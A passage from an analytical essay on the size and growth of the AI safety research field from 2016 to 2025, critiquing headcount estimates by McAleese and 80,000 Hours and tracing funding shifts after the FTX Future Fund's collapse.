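The model overestimates the number of researchers in 2016 by about 50 to 80 per cent, unless the earlier author used a much narrower definition. Starting too high makes growth look too slow. These three groups grew by about 19 per cent a year in the model, but the rate would be nearly 30 per cent a year if they started with 11.5 researchers.

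Other features of the model, however, make the field look smaller in earlier years than it was. It leaves out organisations that closed before 2022, and it can't track people who change jobs. When a safety researcher moves to a new organisation, the model shows a newcomer there but doesn't show that the old organisation was once larger. Issa Rice, who runs AI Watch, lists Christiano at both OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center, and several of Anthropic's staff had earlier worked at OpenAI.

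The distortion is greatest in the last two years. Organisations that started in 2021 or 2022 account for 69 of the 237 researchers in the model, which adds all 69 within about a year. The total of 237 is also out of date, because this table still lists 30 researchers at CHAI, 15 at MIRI and 50 Alignment Forum authors, numbers that McAleese had already revised elsewhere.

He made two forecasts that don't quite match. If his curve is extended, the field grows from about 200 technical researchers in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028. But in his conclusion he predicted growth from about 300 to 1,000 by 2030, or only 16 per cent a year. At 28 per cent a year, 300 researchers would become 1,000 in about five years. His later recount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, fitted a rate of 21 per cent, which is between those two rates.

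The 28 per cent figure is close to the 27 per cent implied by Todd's numbers but does not confirm it, because the two men disagreed by a factor of nearly three about how many researchers there were in 2022, and neither had a real count from an earlier year. Any growth rate between 15 and 40 per cent a year is consistent with what they knew.

### 80,000 Hours' revision from 300 to 400

Until December 2022, the most visible estimate of the whole field's size came from Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. He put the number of people working directly on reducing existential risk from AI at around 300 (90 per cent confidence interval: 100 to 1,500), about two thirds of them on technical research. To get this figure, he went through the organisations in AI Watch and judged what proportion of each one's listed employees did such work.

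AI Watch was a weak basis for this headcount. A reader of McAleese's post complained that the database had no entries for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and lacked several well-known individual researchers. It was also too broad in places. The June 2024 version lists 363 people under OpenAI, in all kinds of jobs, and Rice warns that being on the site doesn't mean that someone makes AI safer. Contributors had recorded no subject for 8,928 of the 9,061 positions and no end date for 6,172, which often makes it impossible to tell who had left.

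Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explained why he had raised his estimate to 400 FTEs, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000. He had spent about two days on the new estimate and three or four hours on the old one. He used three methods: going through AI Watch again, adapting Leech's approach (including its allowance for academics), and adapting McAleese's tables.

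| Method | Technical (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, so that one very high estimate has less influence than in an ordinary average. This gave 312 technical and 107 governance researchers, or 419 in all, which he rounded to 400.

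Hilton's total uses McAleese's tables as one of its three inputs, so it isn't independent support for McAleese's 400. Without those tables, the same calculation gives about 460. Hilton also left out people still building up their skills, while McAleese's "other" row included people in training programmes. Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

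Hilton said he hoped the rise from 300 to 400 reflected a better estimate "rather than a notable change in the number of researchers", so it doesn't show growth.

### Interest, money and mentors

At a 2020 meeting of leaders in effective altruism, respondents thought 28 per cent of the movement's money and labour should go to AI, while 80,000 Hours guessed that the actual share was 13 per cent. Staff of organisations concerned with the long-term future were over-represented at the meeting, but 80,000 Hours found that ordinary members of the movement also wanted a significantly larger share for AI.

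A lack of money was probably not the only reason for this gap. 80,000 Hours thought that causes other than global health were still building capacity and working out what to support. Leech wrote in 2020 that the dedicated safety groups seemed short of people able to train juniors. When a reader asked Hilton in 2022 why the field still had only 300 people, he also mentioned this shortage, which he linked to how few senior people there had been ten years earlier. These are only impressions, but they suggest that the shortage of mentors began well before the largest increases in funding.

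Grants did create posts at particular organisations. CHAI opened with Open Philanthropy's money and by 2022 was the largest named organisation in McAleese's technical table. Its renewed grant works out at about $96,000 a year for each of the 25 researchers he counted there, enough to cover a large part of the cost of a group that trains students. How the 80 people in the table's "other" row came to the field is less clear. Some may have started on their own out of concern about AI, and others may have had small grants or stipends that didn't tie them to an organisation.

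The growth in new organisations is just as hard to interpret. Six of the 18 entries in McAleese's growth table date from 2022, when the FTX Future Fund began making large grants. He expected the field to keep growing because funding was rising and because progress in AI would make the danger easier to believe, but he didn't try to separate the two effects.

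## Late 2022 to 2024: a funder collapses as concern about AI rises

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund lasted nine months; FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within months the dangers of AI had become a mainstream political subject.

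FTX's collapse is the closest the field has come to a natural experiment on how money affects its growth. US prosecutors blamed the collapse on fraud, which was unrelated to how dangerous AI seemed. If money was driving the field's growth, hiring should have slowed in 2023. McAleese published his first headcount six weeks before the bankruptcy, which provides a baseline.

Unfortunately, concern about AI rose at almost the same moment as the money disappeared, and it soon attracted new money.

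### What the Future Fund gave

The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by June 2022 its website listed $132 million across 262 grants and investments, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). Most of this was for causes other than AI. In a 2023 survey of the field's funding, McAleese used the fund's grant database to estimate that about $20 million had gone to AI safety by June and $32 million by August. At that pace, the fund would soon have rivalled Open Philanthropy, which gave over $70 million to AI safety in 2022.

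His examples range from $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant, to $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory. A training programme called ML Safety Scholars received $490,000.

McAleese left out grants made after 1 August because US bankruptcy law can force recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a filing. He warned that even $32 million could be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants it listed.

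Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's red flags were seen in all corners of his empire* cites an unnamed person familiar with the fund, who said that the fund would never pay about $90 million it had promised. That figure covers every cause. If AI safety's share of the unpaid grants matched its 15 per cent share of the $132 million, the field lost about $14 million in promised grants.

The loss of expected money was far larger. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Ville and Jona, 2023) estimates it at several hundred million dollars a year across all the fund's causes, relative to expectations a year earlier. Organisations could not pay salaries with money that nobody had yet promised, but the prospect of it may have encouraged people to start projects or change careers.

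### What happened to the grantees

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund. The money had not arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February.

Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. In February 2023 FTX's new management asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who refused. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million each, had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years from the filing to make one. The University of Toronto decided to return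 its grant in full, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. Others stopped spending theirs. 1Day Sooner, a group working on pandemic preparedness, told Bloomberg that it had received $350,000 in August 2022 and had no immediate plans to use it.

The collapse therefore stopped some work that the fund had already paid for. These reports cover grantees in every field, so it is unclear how much of the stopped work was on AI safety.

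Open Philanthropy, the obvious replacement for the Future Fund, was also cutting back. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism while it worked out how far to raise its standard for grants, which it hoped would take a month or so. It gave FTX's collapse as one reason. It also had less money, partly because shares in Meta had fallen, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook. Because both funders lost money at about the same time, it is hard to isolate the effect of the Future Fund's closure.

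Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, or who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy says it eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers and made separate grants to organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who had started making grants there in October 2022, was soon working full time on these rescue grants and did not return to more normal work until about late January 2023.

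### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The best contemporary evidence of a shortage comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives small grants to individuals and new projects. McAleese estimates that about two thirds of its grants concern AI safety. The fund often supports people who don't yet have a job in the field, so a shortage there would affect newcomers first.

Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, its report on recent grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). At the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending,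 and it put on hold the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met the new standard.

With both cuts, 72 of every 100 grants like those it made in early 2022 would have met the new standard, and only about 43 would have gone ahead without delay.

Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, described the shortfall in an appeal for donations that August. The fund needed $6.2 million to give out $1 million a month for six months and put $200,000 towards its running costs. It expected about $700,000 from donors, and Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million. That would bring the expected income to $2.1 million and leave a gap of $4.1 million.

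Linch attributed much of the drop in donations to the FTX crash, which had left other organisations competing for the same donors, and part of it to falling prices for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Donations also fell because Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants, which had provided 40 per cent of the fund's money in 2022, with the matching offer. That change had little to do with FTX and was made because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent.

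The acute shortage didn't last long. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months, even though he put the remaining gap at $450,000 a month, nearly half of what the fund wanted to spend. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December, according to an update posted with Caleb's *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). They must have given at least $1.75 million by then, which would bring the total with the match to at least $5.25 million.

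Other funds were also turning people away. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had about $5 million to give and received some 600 applications asking for a total of about $150 million. Many of those applicants had probably applied elsewhere too, and Ville and Jona pointed out that nobody knew how many of the rejected projects were good enough to fund.

Wentworth (2023) reported in *Alignment grantmaking is funding-limited right now* that for years grantmakers had told him they had money left over after funding every promising person and project. By July 2023, they were telling him they didn't have enough. He was an LTFF grantee relaying casual conversations, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the fund's accounts.

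Readers of his post disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was short of grantmakers or money. One had asked its staff, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough. Another replied that a funder raises its standard for grants when money is short. Both could be right, because Open Philanthropy had raised its standard in 2022 and by September 2023 was struggling to evaluate applications. Cotra was then its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and Ville and Jona reported that the wider team was trying to fill 16 positions.

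### Public concern in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. The institute's 2015 letter had been mild, but this one asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing this statement was much stronger evidence of a person's beliefs than signing the 2015 letter.

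Neither document shows how many researchers changed their minds, but they made it easier for a scientist to take up the subject without seeming eccentric. In July, one reader of Wentworth's post wrote of being stunned at a London conference by how many skilled people were moving into interpretability from other fields. Wentworth expected the publicity to attract both researchers and funders, and thought the researchers might arrive sooner. If so, rising concern would have caused some of the funding shortage by increasing the number of applicants before new donors were ready to give.

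New donors started to appear. According to another comment on Wentworth's post, some wealthy people were approaching professors in the field, but the professors had no good way to spend the money. Longview Philanthropy told Ville and Jona that it knew of very roughly $20 million to $100 million in additional AI safety donations likely to arrive in 2024.

### Government and company money

The British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, a month after the pause letter. This was worth about $125 million at the time, nearly four times the Future Fund's AI safety grants. The government did not say how many years the money would cover, and one reader of McAleese's funding survey guessed $20 million for 2024. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, where McAleese counted 75 workers in 2025.

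The US National Science Foundation offered $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024 for research on making machine learning systems safe, including ways to detect unusual inputs and to examine the internal logic of trained models. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million total.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The team had about 20 members and was led by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, including academics and graduate students.

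OpenAI's new team probably added few people to the field at first, because it absorbed the company's existing alignment group and McAleese had already counted 20 technical safety researchers at OpenAI in 2022. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and moved most of the remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Losing all 20 positions would have reduced the 300 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2022 by about 7 per cent. The actual loss is hard to measure, but it was smaller because some of those people continued to work on safety elsewhere.

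The effects of belief and money are hard to separate in all these cases. The British government and OpenAI created posts because someone in charge had become concerned about AI, or at least wanted to respond to other people's concern. A researcher who took one of those jobs may have done so only for the salary.

### Adding up the grants

McAleese's funding survey, which he updated in January 2025, covers research on reducing risks from advanced AI and leaves out work on fairness, privacy and disinformation. He downloaded the main funders' grant databases and added up the AI safety grants by year. He left out Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid counting the same money twice. Those grants came to $3.1 million in 2023, a small part of the overall total but nearly half of what the LTFF gave out.

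His figures for 2023 and 2024 appear below with the best available ones for 2022, in millions of dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mostly from Tallinn.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Over 70 | 46 | 64 |
| SFF | 18 (all causes) | 30 | 13 |
| LTFF | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | About 125 | 80 | 81 |

Grants from these funders fell by roughly a third in 2023 and did not recover in 2024. The Future Fund's closure accounts for $32 million of the drop and Open Philanthropy for another $24 million, while SFF gave $12 million more than the year before. Part of Open Philanthropy's decline may only reflect the timing of its multi-year grants. (Coefficient Giving has since published its own figure for 2024.)

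Two of McAleese's figures for 2023 are questionable. His final figure for Open Philanthropy is $46 million, but in the autumn of that year Ville and Jona found $36 million in its grants for January to July and projected about $60 million for the whole year. Unless McAleese classified the grants differently, his figure would mean that Open Philanthropy gave only $10 million in the last five months. His $30 million for SFF looks slightly high, because SFF expected to give $30 million to $42 million to all its causes that year. He classed about two thirds of its 2024 giving as AI safety, and the same share in 2023 would be $20 million to $28 million.

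Money from outside this group grew. McAleese's 2024 total of $111 million also includes $10 million from the NSF, $9.9 million of OpenAI's grants, $5 million from the Future of Life Institute, $3 million from a fund set up by AI companies, and $2.5 million from smaller sources. Together these come to $30 million, close to the amount the Future Fund had given. Some of this may be Open Philanthropy's money counted twice, since Open Philanthropy contributed to the NSF programme and McAleese mentions no adjustment for that.

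By 2024, new funders with different priorities had roughly replaced the lost $32 million. The NSF funds universities and established non-profits, and OpenAI chose its own research topics. Neither was much help to someone who needed a few months' stipend to try alignment research, as LTFF grantees often do.

### What the companies spent

AI companies don't publish their spending on safety, so McAleese estimated what their safety teams would cost if they were non-profits:

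cost = team size × median salary × 2

He doubled the salary to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He chose that multiplier after looking at the tax returns of two non-profits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6m–$15m |
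| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9m–$20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2m–$32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2m–$5.5m |

The estimates for the four companies total $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That range is narrower than the sum of the four rows' ranges because the model treats the errors for different companies as independent.

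Using MIRI's ratio as the multiplier would reduce the total to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to $53 million. Anthropic's cost per person should also be $720,000 by McAleese's own rule, which would add about $3 million. McAleese thought $32 million was probably too low, because companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing than the non-profits do.

The formula can't help show whether money attracts researchers, because it calculates the money from the number of researchers. If Anthropic hired ten more people, its estimated spending would automatically rise by $6 million, and a chart would show funding and headcount rising in proportion. The team sizes aren't a new count either. The midpoints for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 50 people, close to the 55 technical researchers McAleese had listed at those companies in 2022.

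Comparing these figures with the earliest ones also exaggerates growth, because the 2014 to 2017 series is based on $300,000 per company researcher, while McAleese's figures average about $500,000. Company spending rose twentyfold, from $1.6 million in 2016 to $32 million in this estimate, but the implied number of researchers rose only elevenfold.

### Did hiring stall?

Google DeepMind reported that its teams working on safety and alignment grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. A staff member estimated that the teams had 30 to 50 people in total in August 2024, depending on who is counted. Those growth rates imply about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022, which fits McAleese's estimate of 20.

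But Google pays those salaries, so FTX's bankruptcy gave it no reason to stop hiring. A better test would be the independent researchers, students and small non-profits that depended on grants. McAleese put most of the independent researchers and students in the "other" row of his 2022 count, which has 80 people. Even if a third of those 80 people had left in 2023, the loss would have been well within his margin of error.

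Nobody seems to have made a full headcount in 2023 or 2024. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Future Fund team, uses the existing estimate of 300 technical researchers and adds only that it sounds plausible. The closest thing to a new count is *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a November 2023 survey that estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on each line of research. For example, it lists 13 FTEs testing what AI models can do at the Alignment Research Center and about 50 elsewhere.

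Adding up these estimates would not give a reliable total, because one person can work on several lines of research. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, often gives wide ranges. It listed "1-10" FTEs for one small group, whose leader replied that the average for the year was 2. A few dozen such entries could put the total off by a hundred people or more.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers 2023 and 2024 only in retrospect. It found about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, twice the 2022 figure, though partly because McAleese had a broader list. Even if both totals are right, they fit very different histories, including the two paths below. The field could have grown by the same percentage every year, or it could have stopped growing for a year after FTX's collapse and then caught up.

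| September | Steady growth | Stall, then recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 300 |
| 2023 | 378 | 300 |
| 2024 | 476 | 424 |
| 2025 | 600 | 600 |

Only a count in 2023 or 2024 could have distinguished between them, and by September 2024 the difference would have been 52 people, too small for McAleese's method to detect.

The number of applicants is better documented. It kept rising after the money fell, which is consistent with growing concern about AI bringing people in. But applications to the LTFF had already doubled in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and they rose by only another 30 per cent in early 2023. One commenter on Wentworth's post attributed much of the demand to FTX, saying that the Future Fund's money and the promise of more had persuaded people to start projects in 2022, and that they were now looking for another funder. The commenter also thought the fund's money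 had been easy to get, although McAleese put its acceptance rate at just 4 per cent. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the LTFF, said that applications also came from people who had just finished the training programme MATS and wanted to continue their research.

The LTFF's applicants would have included former FTX grantees, MATS graduates and people alarmed by ChatGPT. The fund did not publish a breakdown of these groups, so the rise in applications is only moderate evidence that concern about AI was drawing people into the field. There is stronger evidence that a lack of money limited what applicants could do next. In mid-2023 the fund was holding back grants it had already judged worth making, including some for people who were ready to start work.

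## 2025: the recount and how its method shapes the growth rate

McAleese counted the field again in September 2025, three years after his first headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations with 629 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs. Three of the technical organisations had closed by then, leaving 67 with 604 FTEs. He fitted curves to the technical data for 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 24 per cent a year in organisations and 21 per cent in FTEs.

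The 21 per cent growth rate is much less reliable than the totals. McAleese had no headcounts for most earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been the size it was in 2025. Applying his 2022 assumption to the same list gives about 29 per cent.

### Who is on the new list

McAleese said he used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for organisations. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data. McAleese estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and output, and for large companies he also used their published research agendas. Unlike in 2022, he gave no ranges.

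Eight organisations have 250 of the 604 active FTEs, led by the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 and Anthropic with 40. More than half of the active groups have five people or fewer.

The printed tables differ slightly from the totals in the text. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which helps newcomers carry out short research projects, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30 FTEs, so the technical table now has 69 rows, 66 of them active. The non-technical table has 45 rows and 489 FTEs.

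Comparing the technical tables from 2022 and 2025 row by row shows where the additional people came from.

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 groups active on both lists | 167 | 223 |
| 4 groups that had stopped technical work or left the list | 30 | 0 |
| "Other": independent researchers, students and trainees | 80 | 0 |
| 20 older entries missing from the 2022 list | 0 | 143 |
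| 29 groups that started in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The 17 groups on both lists grew by only about 10 per cent a year. Anthropic and Apart Research account for 51 of the 56 FTEs the 17 groups added. McAleese's figures for six of the groups fell, including those for OpenAI and Berkeley's CHAI. Groups that did not exist in 2022 added far more people than the established ones did.

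McAleese's rounded total of 300 for 2022 and his 604 for 2025 imply growth of 26 per cent a year. But the 2025 list includes 143 FTEs at older groups that he missed the first time, which makes growth look too fast. It also no longer has an "other" row and includes only two individual researchers, which makes growth look too slow.

A fairer comparison covers only people at organisations. McAleese counted 197 of them in 2022, not including those in the 20 missing entries. If those entries were already at their 2025 size, the 2022 total was 340, and growth since then was 21 per cent a year. If they were half that size, growth was about 31 per cent. If they had no researchers in 2022, it was 45 per cent, but that is implausible because several were well established. The rate for these three years was therefore probably between 20 and 35 per cent, if McAleese's estimates for individual organisations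 are roughly right.

His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He compared this with the 2025 total of 604 and concluded that the model was about 20 per cent too low. Without the 20 entries that the first list had missed, the 2025 total would be 461, slightly below the prediction, so the model's error may come entirely from the longer list.

The non-technical figures rose from about 100 to 500, or 71 per cent a year, but they are harder to compare because the 2022 list consisted mostly of researchers. The 2025 list also includes campaigners, such as the 20 FTEs at Pause AI, as well as 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, a regulator.

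The effect can be large. McAleese's final figures for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence were 4 FTEs in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of the centre then told him that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6, worked on relevant topics. McAleese agreed that he might have overestimated the numbers at some organisations of this kind.

He also reported that a linear model fits the non-technical data well and describes growth of about 30 per cent a year. A linear model adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time, and the 30 per cent can be at most an average over the period.

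### One list, two growth rates

In both surveys, McAleese inferred each organisation's past size from its present size and founding date (back-casting), but he used different assumptions. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from its founding. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size since its founding, which he described as a simpler model.

Suppose a field consists of two groups with 30 researchers each in 2025, one founded in 2010 and the other in 2020. Only the first group existed in 2015. If that group always had 30 people, the field grew from 30 to 60 in ten years, or about 7 per cent a year. If the group began with one person and grew by the same number each year, it gained 29 people in 15 years and had about 11 by 2015. The field then grew from 11 to 60, or about 19 per cent a year.

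| Rule | 2015 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present size since founding | 30 | 60 | 7% |
| Straight line from one person | 11 | 60 | 19% |

Both versions use the same two groups, founding dates and present sizes. (McAleese's 2022 post says that the straight line began at zero, while he later remembered it as one. Starting from zero would raise the second rate to 20 per cent.)

The table below applies both rules to all 69 entries on his technical list and sets the results beside estimates from other sources.

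| Year | Present size since founding | Straight line from one person | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, from a reader's memory |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | 11 to 14 at the four main groups |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277, from McAleese's first count |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |
| Fitted growth a year, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | 29% | |

The first column reproduces McAleese's 21 per cent, so it is probably very close to his own calculation. Its figure for 2015 is too high, as he accepted when a reader questioned it. The column counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010, the year the company began. The straight-line rule gives much better figures for 2015 and 2016, but its figure for 2022 looks too low.

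Neither rule fits Anthropic well, for example. McAleese counted 15 technical safety researchers there in 2022, whereas the straight-line rule gives about 11 and the constant rule gives 40. McAleese pointed out that the straight-line rule would also be inaccurate for an organisation that hires quickly and then stops growing.

His published growth rate fell from 28 per cent in the first survey to 21 per cent in the second. The old rule gives 29 per cent on the new list, so the drop does not show a slowdown. The starting year also affects the rate. Even the constant rule gives 27 per cent if the curve begins in 2015 instead of 2010.

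Another drawback of the constant rule is that it assumes no organisation hires anyone after its first year. The total can rise only when a new organisation appears, so the 21 per cent is the growth in organisations weighted by their present size. This is why it is close to the 24 per cent for organisations. Neither rate can show whether existing groups hired faster when they had more money, which is one of the main things a headcount series should show.

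One reader estimated that research to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year and suggested that safety, at 21 per cent, was falling behind. That might be true, but the gap nearly disappears if safety grew by 29 per cent, and McAleese's data can't show whether safety is falling behind.

### Readers' objections

Several readers thought the list left people out. One was surprised by how few technical safety researchers it showed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's estimate of 30. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating the number of researchers at companies that had grown quickly.

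A researcher at CHAI called the figure of 10 for the organisation a major undercount and estimated 18. Correcting both CHAI and DeepMind would add about 18 FTEs, or 3 per cent of the total.

The same researcher's more serious criticism was that McAleese had counted the staff of AI safety organisations rather than everyone working on AI safety. Many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and some employees of safety organisations do other work. The researcher expected the missing academics to outnumber the employees wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he was using staff numbers as a stand-in for the size of the field, and said he might add an "other" row.

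The researcher also said many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has one group based in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese asked for the names of any organisations he had missed.

Another reader argued that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising. His first survey implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his second more than 100. The reader suggested that McAleese was gradually discovering people who had been in the field for years. If so, he had presumably missed many current researchers too, and the reader calculated that the true 2025 number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate. McAleese replied that he had added organisations to the list but had also changed the growth model.

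The change of model explains most of the revision for 2016, so the reader's calculation mostly reflects a change of method. Under the old rule, the new list would give about 34 researchers that year, compared with about 25 in the first survey.

The reader was still right that McAleese had missed people. The 20 older entries absent from his first list had 143 FTEs in 2025. If they had between half that number and all of it in 2022, his first total should have been roughly 25 to 50 per cent higher, although he had probably counted a few of those people under "other". If the new list omits a similar share, the technical field had about 750 to 900 FTEs in 2025.

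### When the groups started

Founding dates are the only part of McAleese's series that doesn't depend on back-casting. His two tables give the following numbers of organisations by founding year.

| Year | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | 5 | 6 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
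| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 |

Technical AI safety groups began forming faster in 2021. Eleven date from 2015 to 2020, compared with 23 from 2021 and 2022. Founders' existing worries about AI and the growing supply of grants explain those 23 better than the public alarm that followed ChatGPT, because most of them must have started before OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022.

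The number of new technical groups fell from 14 to 10 in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, and recovered in 2024. This is consistent with a lack of money limiting new projects, but a drop this small could easily be chance.

The number of non-technical organisations grew later, and 18 of the 45 date from 2023 and 2024. These 18 include the British and American government institutes and the European AI Office, all set up as AI became a major political issue. The increase fits the explanation that public concern led to new posts, at least in government.

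The new list shows fewer groups for 2025, and one reader thought the curves were beginning to level off. McAleese answered that the year wasn't over. New organisations also take time to get noticed. His September 2022 table listed six technical groups founded that year, and the new list has 14 for 2022. The count for 2021 rose from three to nine. The five groups listed for 2025 are probably well short of the final number.

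Like the old list, the new one probably misses groups that have closed, which would make its counts for earlier years too low. Only three technical groups on it have a closing date, and Encultured AI, a small company on the 2022 list, is missing. The increase in new organisations is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

Some of the dates are also doubtful. In the new list, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague starts in 2023, but McAleese had already counted two researchers there in 2022. He dated DeepMind to 2012 in the first survey and 2010 in the second. Because MIRI changed direction, it appears both as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation that opened the same year.

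### Broader counts of people

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. The organisation's earlier figure, Hilton's 400 full-time equivalents in January 2023, covered direct work on reducing existential risk. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth, because the new wording is broader and doesn't refer to full-time equivalents. The new estimate is compatible with McAleese's total of 1,100, especially if he missed many academics.

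McAleese also looked at Google Scholar, where researchers choose the subject tags on their own profiles. He found 45 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. He took this growth of at least 88 per cent a year as evidence that the field had grown. It probably had, but the count also rises when a political scientist who has studied technology regulation for a decade adds the tag because the term has become popular.

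Counting researchers through their conference papers doesn't require a list of organisations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for terms used in safety or ethics research, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. The remaining papers had 20,690 authors, whom they classified by the terms in their papers.

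| Authors | At least one paper | At least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Ethics only | 7,264 | 1,003 |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 2,328 |

Requiring a second paper removes the 87 per cent of safety-only authors who appear on only one. Some of them were probably students who went on to other subjects, or specialists who helped with one project.

But 1,233 is also a poor estimate of the number of committed safety researchers. An author moves into the mixed group if any of their papers contains an ethics term, and people who write many papers are more likely to use one eventually. That may be why mixed authors outnumber safety-only authors by nearly two to one among those with at least two papers. The two groups together contain 3,561 people who published repeatedly and did at least some work related to safety. This figure covers almost six years, so it includes people who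 had left the field by 2025.

These author counts suggest that McAleese's 604 underestimates the number of people who contribute to technical safety research, though not necessarily the number who do it full time.

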